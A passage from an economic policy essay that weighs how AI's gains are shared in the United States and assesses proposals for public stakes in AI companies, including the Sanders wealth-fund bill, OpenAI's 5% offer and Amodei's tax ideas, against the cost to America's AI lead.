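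There is still little evidence that AI is taking investment from the rest of the economy. Goldman Sachs put the loss from higher borrowing costs at only about $10 billion. In September 2026, Roytburg quoted a Chicago manager who told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without data centres. If so, data centres were giving work to many builders who would otherwise have been idle. Housebuilding was weak at the time, but high interest rates had several causes besides AI.

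### Adding up the channels

The figures for the channels can't be added together because some are annual flows, others are changes in wealth, and several include much more than AI.

| Channel | Best available figure | Who gains or loses most | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay | Up 3.7% in real terms, 2022–2025 | Employees, high earners possibly most | Unknown |
| Labour share | Down 3.4 points of GDI since 2021 | Owners gain relative to workers | Unknown, probably small |
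| Jobs | 13% relative fall for young workers in the most exposed occupations | Recent graduates lose | Estimated, disputed |
| Chip profits | Nvidia's up from $4.4 billion to $72.9 billion in two years | Shareholders, mostly in the richest tenth | Measured |
| Free and cheap AI | $97 billion in 2024 | Frequent users | Estimated |
| Federal revenue | None | Taxpayers | Unknown |
| State and local revenue | Virginia's tax exemption cost $928 million in a year | Counties with data centres gain, other taxpayers lose | Partly measured |
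| Electricity | $23.1 billion over three years in the PJM region | Households and businesses in that region lose | Estimated |
| Other investment | About $10 billion lost through borrowing costs | Firms that borrow | Estimated |

Shareholders received the largest measured gain, while the most widespread gain came from free services. A nurse who uses a chatbot and owns few shares has probably gained something from AI, but mostly because the technology exists, not because her country leads in it.

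### The four questions, four years in

The United States clearly leads in AI models and computing power, but its lead in AI use is less clear. Investors put more than $470 billion into private American AI companies between 2013 and 2024, compared with about $50 billion in the European Union, according to the Council of Economic Advisers.

It is too early to say that the AI lead has made American national income grow faster than other countries'. The American economy has grown faster than Europe's, but the Council itself notes that the two were on different paths before AI, and attributes the difference to stronger productivity growth and a better business climate in the United States. Building data centres has added to demand, but the gains from using them are not yet clear in output per hour.

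Typical pay has not visibly risen because of AI. Average real pay has grown at about half the pace of productivity. The best evidence that AI has affected jobs points to job losses among young workers. Competition has spread the gains more than policy has, by giving users good tools for little or no money. Since the federal government has not tried to share AI profits on any scale, the American record so far can't show whether doing so would weaken the lead.

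Four years is also a short time compared with how long earlier technologies took to affect the economy. In 1975, four years after Intel began selling the microprocessor, it had no detectable effect on American pay, and the productivity gains were still twenty years away. AI is spreading faster, so its effects may appear sooner, but most of the pay data so far describe workers who had barely begun to use it.

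## Plans for public shares in AI companies and what they would cost the lead

In 2026 American politicians and AI executives proposed several plans to give the public a stake in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the public to own half of every large AI company, while OpenAI has reportedly discussed 5 percent. Nobody has tried either plan, so estimates of how much each would weaken the American lead have to rely on how it would change what investors, founders and engineers earn, and on how such people responded to earlier taxes.

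### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. A company would have to pay if it took in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The bill would cover Nvidia as well as OpenAI.

Companies would pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury, which would place them in a public wealth fund. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. If a company underpaid, the government's portion would rise to 60 percent. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

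A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by House and Senate leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors to each company's board as those votes allowed. The directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without being sued for it.

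Bernie Sanders wants this control as much as the money. In a press release from his Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Critics who warn that the bill would slow American AI are therefore partly describing what he intends.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill, now numbered S. 4825, unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The broader idea has more support, including from the Democratic senator Brian Schatz and President Trump, according to Semafor's *Debatable*.

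### Smaller stakes and ordinary taxes

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, and by July the Financial Times had reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. That stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants every leading American laboratory to contribute the same percentage. The talks had gone on for more than a year but were still "conceptual", The Decoder reported, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

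Trump told reporters on 5 June that a public stake "would be a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Five days later he said it would make the public "very rich". He had talked of meeting technology executives about it, but they had reportedly not received invitations, according to Mitchell's *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’* (2026). Vice President JD Vance prefers "pre-distribution", in this case giving people shares, to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

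Trump's officials disagree about who should hold the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours Trump Accounts, according to Fortune (2026). Trump Accounts, created by the 2025 tax law, are investment accounts for children, so a 50-year-old who lost his job to AI would get nothing from one.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, starts from job losses instead of ownership. He first proposes measures to slow them, such as wage insurance, which pays people part of the lost pay when they have to take a worse job, and tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, which a government could fund by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital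 accounts, which would give everyone some investments.

Amodei argues for American leadership in the same essay. He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. He thinks leadership and broadly shared gains are compatible because powerful AI could make growth so fast that governments would no longer need to worry much about taxes slowing it. His plan depends on that growth and on politicians agreeing to the taxes after AI companies have become richer and more influential.

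| Plan | What the public would receive | Who would control it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Half of each large AI company, in new shares | A seven-member commission, with votes and board seats | Bill introduced, unlikely to pass |
| OpenAI | 5% of each leading laboratory | Undecided | Early talks, reported in July |
| Trump and Vance | A stake of unstated size | Undecided between a fund and children's accounts | Statements of interest |
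| Amodei | Income support from taxes, or capital accounts | The government, without owning AI companies | Proposals in an essay |

The Congressional Research Service's August overview, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, still treated all such stakes as proposals.

### Where $1,000 each would come from

Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people. But Congress would have to approve the spending every year, and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead.

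It's much less clear where the cash would come from. The fund would own half of companies worth $14 trillion, so those companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in 2024, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices. Many AI companies have no profit to pay out. Elon Musk's xAI is losing money and OpenAI expects to, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

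If the companies paid dividends worth 1 percent of their value, which is close to what large American companies usually pay, each person would get about $205. The fund could make up the difference by selling shares, though under the bill no payment can require a sale. Selling 5 percent of its shares each year would cut the public's stake from 50 percent to about 30 percent in ten years. The commission could instead use its votes to demand higher dividends. But dividends of $700 billion would exceed Goldman Sachs's estimate of American AI investment in 2026, so they would compete directly with the spending that keeps the United States ahead.

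If share prices halved, a 5 percent payout would fall to about $510 a person. Sanders replies that the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would indeed have paid nothing for the shares, but households that had come to rely on $1,000 would lose half of it. Such payments can vary widely. Alaska's oil dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska bases the amount it can withdraw from its fund on a five-year average value, while Sanders would use a one-year average, so a crash would reach households sooner under his plan.

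OpenAI's plan would pay far less. A 5 percent stake in the company, paying out 5 percent of its value each year, would give each American about $6 a year. If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave a 5 percent stake, the payment would be about $100 a year.

Even the $1,000 Sanders payout, about 1 percent of GDP, is small compared with what people might need if AI replaced most workers. Aran Nayebi's *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) models a basic income costing 11 percent of GDP, or roughly $10,000 a person in the United States today. To pay for it, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation if the government collected 15 percent of the profits from AI, or about three times as productive if it collected 33 percent.

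In Nayebi's model, competition makes the basic income harder to fund because it turns profits into lower prices. A public fund has the same problem, since the public gains as a shareholder when AI companies can charge high prices but also pays those prices as a customer. A fund is best understood as insurance against AI companies keeping most of the gains. The shares will be valuable if that happens; otherwise, households should receive more of the benefit through cheaper goods and services.

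### Why oil is easier to tax

Supporters of a fund often cite Norway and Alaska. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and has saved about $2 trillion, while Alaska's fund holds more than $89 billion, according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that those governments already owned or controlled the oil, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Sanders replies that the public supplied the raw material for AI too, because companies built their models from the public's books, songs and code.

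Sanders may be right about what is fair, but fairness doesn't determine how companies will respond. Norway can take most of the profit from its North Sea oil because companies can't move the fields abroad. Its rich residents can leave, however, and dozens moved to Switzerland because the government raised its wealth tax to 1.1 percent in 2022.

Norway's oil tax also discourages investment less than the rate suggests, because the government shares the costs. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a field that brings in $15 billion. Through tax deductions and refunds, the state in effect pays $7.8 billion of the cost and later receives $11.7 billion of the income. The company pays the other $2.2 billion and receives $3.3 billion, so it earns the same 50 percent return as it would without the tax.

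AI companies can move abroad to avoid taxes more easily than oil fields can, but less easily than rich Norwegians. A finished data centre can't move, but a company can build the next one in any country with enough electricity and access to chips. A trained model is a set of files that its owner could copy abroad in a day. Customers mostly stay where they are, so taxes on what people buy are harder to avoid. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that consumption taxes may become governments' main source of revenue if AI displaces human labour. A nurse would pay those taxes too, so she would gain only if the government gave her back more than she paid.

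Sanders's bill includes rules to keep companies from leaving. If a foreign company bought an American AI company, the United States would still tax it as American if the old owners held more than half of its shares, or if its managers and a large part of its business stayed in the country. The rules would make it hard for OpenAI to escape by changing its legal address, but would not stop its engineers from founding a new company in London or Toronto.

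### What earlier taxes did to inventors

In *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (2022), Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues followed American inventors from 1920 onwards as states changed their taxes. When a state raised its personal income tax rate by one percentage point, it had about 4 percent fewer patents. When it raised its corporate tax rate by the same amount, it had about 6 percent fewer. The average quality of the patents did not change.

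Those numbers are too large to apply to a whole country, because some inventors moved to another state and kept working in the United States. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson (2017) studied scientists with exceptionally many patents and found that when a state tax cut raised their after-tax income by 1 percent, the number moving there rose by about 1.8 percent relative to the number leaving. The national record also suggests a weaker effect, since American companies led in computers and aircraft despite the high taxes of the 1950s.

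Inventors' moves between countries matter more for a national lead than moves within one. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) covers the most successful inventors in eight rich countries since 1977. When the share of an extra dollar they could keep after tax fell by 1 percent, the number of foreign inventors in the country fell by about 1 percent, and the number of domestic ones by only 0.03 percent.

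The difference matters for AI because American laboratories rely heavily on foreigners. According to MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, only 37 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States. If the top tax rate rose from 40 to 46 percent, a researcher would keep 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, or 10 percent less. Out of 1,000 top researchers, the country would eventually lose about one of the 370 who are home-grown and 63 of the 630 who are foreign.

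That loss would matter, but it probably wouldn't end the United States' lead. The estimate may also be too high. Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes if their employer did more of its research there, and American laboratories do most of their research in the United States. A researcher who left OpenAI for lower taxes would also have few places to go with as much computing power.

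*Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (2022), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, argues that taxing successful innovators can make ordinary workers poorer, because new ideas raise everyone's income. Patent counts don't capture this cost. If a tax pays for a $1,000 benefit for a worker earning $50,000, but eventually lowers wages by 3 percent by discouraging new ideas, the worker ends up $500 worse off. Jones concludes that the best top tax rate is far lower than economists calculate when they ignore this effect. Nordhaus's estimate of how little innovators keep of the value they create strengthens the argument, because it means the public loses far more than the innovator when an innovation doesn't happen.

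Jones's conclusion depends on how strongly people respond to very large rewards. In *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues argue that the response is weak, because the most valuable inventions earn so much that their inventors would have gone ahead even at a higher tax rate. A founder who expects to make $2 billion will probably still start the company if she expects to keep $1 billion. But her investors could respond by putting their money into another industry or country.

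### Why the levy would not be a one-time tax

In theory, a one-time levy on shares does less harm than a tax on income, provided people believe the government won't repeat it. An income tax reduces the reward for future work, while a surprise levy takes part of the value of work already done, so it can't discourage that work. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen found that most attempts at such levies after the two world wars failed because long debates gave owners time to move their wealth. Japan under American occupation was the main exception.

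Sanders calls his tax "one-time", but the bill would also tax companies each time they issued new shares. For every share a company sold to an investor, it would have to give another to the fund.

Today, if a laboratory spent $10 billion on a data centre that added $15 billion to the company's value, its private owners would gain $5 billion. Under the bill, private investors would still pay the full $10 billion, but half of the added value, $7.5 billion, would belong to the fund. The private owners would together lose $2.5 billion, so they would build the data centre only if they expected it to add more than $20 billion. Norway avoids this problem by paying its share of the costs.

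The additional tax would not apply to data centres that companies paid for with profits or loans. It would fall most heavily on laboratories that lose money, because they have to sell shares. The rule on separating businesses would make this worse. Alphabet currently develops Google's AI models with its advertising profits, and an independent Google AI company would have to raise much of that money from investors.

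The tax would also apply to shares that companies give their staff, including awards made before the bill passed. If a laboratory paid an engineer $1 million in shares, it would have to give the fund another $1 million. Start-ups would owe half their shares once their AI revenue passed $200 million, so investors would have to plan for that.

These provisions would probably damage the American lead more than the initial transfer would. Congress could avoid most of that damage by dropping the additional tax and exempting new companies for some years, but the public's stake would then shrink as companies sold more shares.

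A smaller stake would deter much less investment. If the fund took 5 percent of the value added by the same data centre, private owners would still gain $4.25 billion, and they would gain something at any public share below a third. For less profitable projects, that limit would be lower. OpenAI's proposal would therefore do little harm to investment, but households would also receive very little from it.

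Amodei's proposed taxes are harder to assess because he gives no rates. A higher capital gains tax would apply to investors in every industry, so it would give them no reason to prefer other industries to AI. It might still lead some founders to move abroad or hold on to their shares to avoid it. If he is right that AI will soon do much of the research itself, rewards for human inventors will matter less and funding for chips and electricity will matter more. In that case, taxes on company profits would be safest if, like Norway's, they let companies deduct their full investment.

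### The government as owner and regulator

Many of the objections are about control rather than money. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, expects government representatives on company boards to dampen innovation.

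DeHaven worries that a government can't be neutral towards companies it partly owns: "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them." OpenAI's offer became public days after Washington had delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that if the government had owned 5 percent of the company, it would have had a financial interest in decisions about limiting a model's release. Ethan Zuckerman suspects that this financial interest is part of the attraction for AI laboratories. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, he argues that they may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

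Owning half of every large AI company would also give a public fund a reason to prefer less price competition. When Anthropic wins a customer from OpenAI by cutting its price, Anthropic's shareholders gain and OpenAI's lose. A fund that owned half of both would lose on balance. Sanders's bill bans the commission from coordinating competitors and bans using the fund to rescue failing AI companies. But even without coordination, directors could see that their main shareholder gains nothing from a price war.

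A government can receive income from shares in AI companies without controlling the companies. The Financial Express reported that two law professors have proposed a tax paid in shares that would not give the government a controlling stake. Non-voting shares would entitle the public to the same dividends, but neither the White House nor Congress could use them to run a company. Supporters who mainly want the money would lose little. Sanders could no longer use the shares to slow AI down, though he could pursue that through regulation.

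### What happened when chip subsidies came with conditions

The United States has already tried requiring public benefits in return for supporting companies in a technology race. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories. In 2023 the Commerce Department announced that any company seeking more than $150 million would have to help its factory and construction workers find affordable childcare. The company would also have to share part of its profits with the government if they were much higher than it had forecast.

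Companies complained about the subsidy conditions, and TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, called some of them unacceptable. But TSMC later took a grant of up to $6.6 billion, agreed to share excess profits, and in 2025 promised to invest another $100 billion in Arizona. The conditions clearly didn't drive TSMC away, but its decision doesn't prove that they did no harm, because it also wanted to avoid American tariffs. A company can turn down a subsidy if it dislikes the terms, which makes conditions on subsidies safer for a country's lead than a compulsory levy.

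They also bring in much less. The Commerce Department capped a company's profit-sharing payments at 75 percent of its grant. For TSMC that meant at most about $5 billion, or less than $15 for each American. The childcare rule could help an electrician only if they worked at the factory.

The Trump administration has instead taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, using the CHIPS Act and other laws, according to the American Action Forum. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion of grants that Intel was due to receive into about 10 percent of the company, without taking board seats. Intel said the deal also ended the profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion in grants it had already received. The government paid $20.47 a share, and the price later reached about $120, according to betterthanrandom's *Wind of change*. At that price the stake was worth about $52 billion, far more than the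 cap on profit-sharing would have allowed and more than the 5 percent stake in OpenAI.

Intel's shares could just as easily have fallen, and one lucky purchase is little evidence of how the next one would turn out. But the deal gave the public a large gain without taking money from Intel's factories, because the government bought its shares with money it had already promised. Households have not received any of that gain. As DeHaven points out, the United States has no formal sovereign wealth fund, and the president can't create one by executive order, so paying the gain out would require a vote in Congress.
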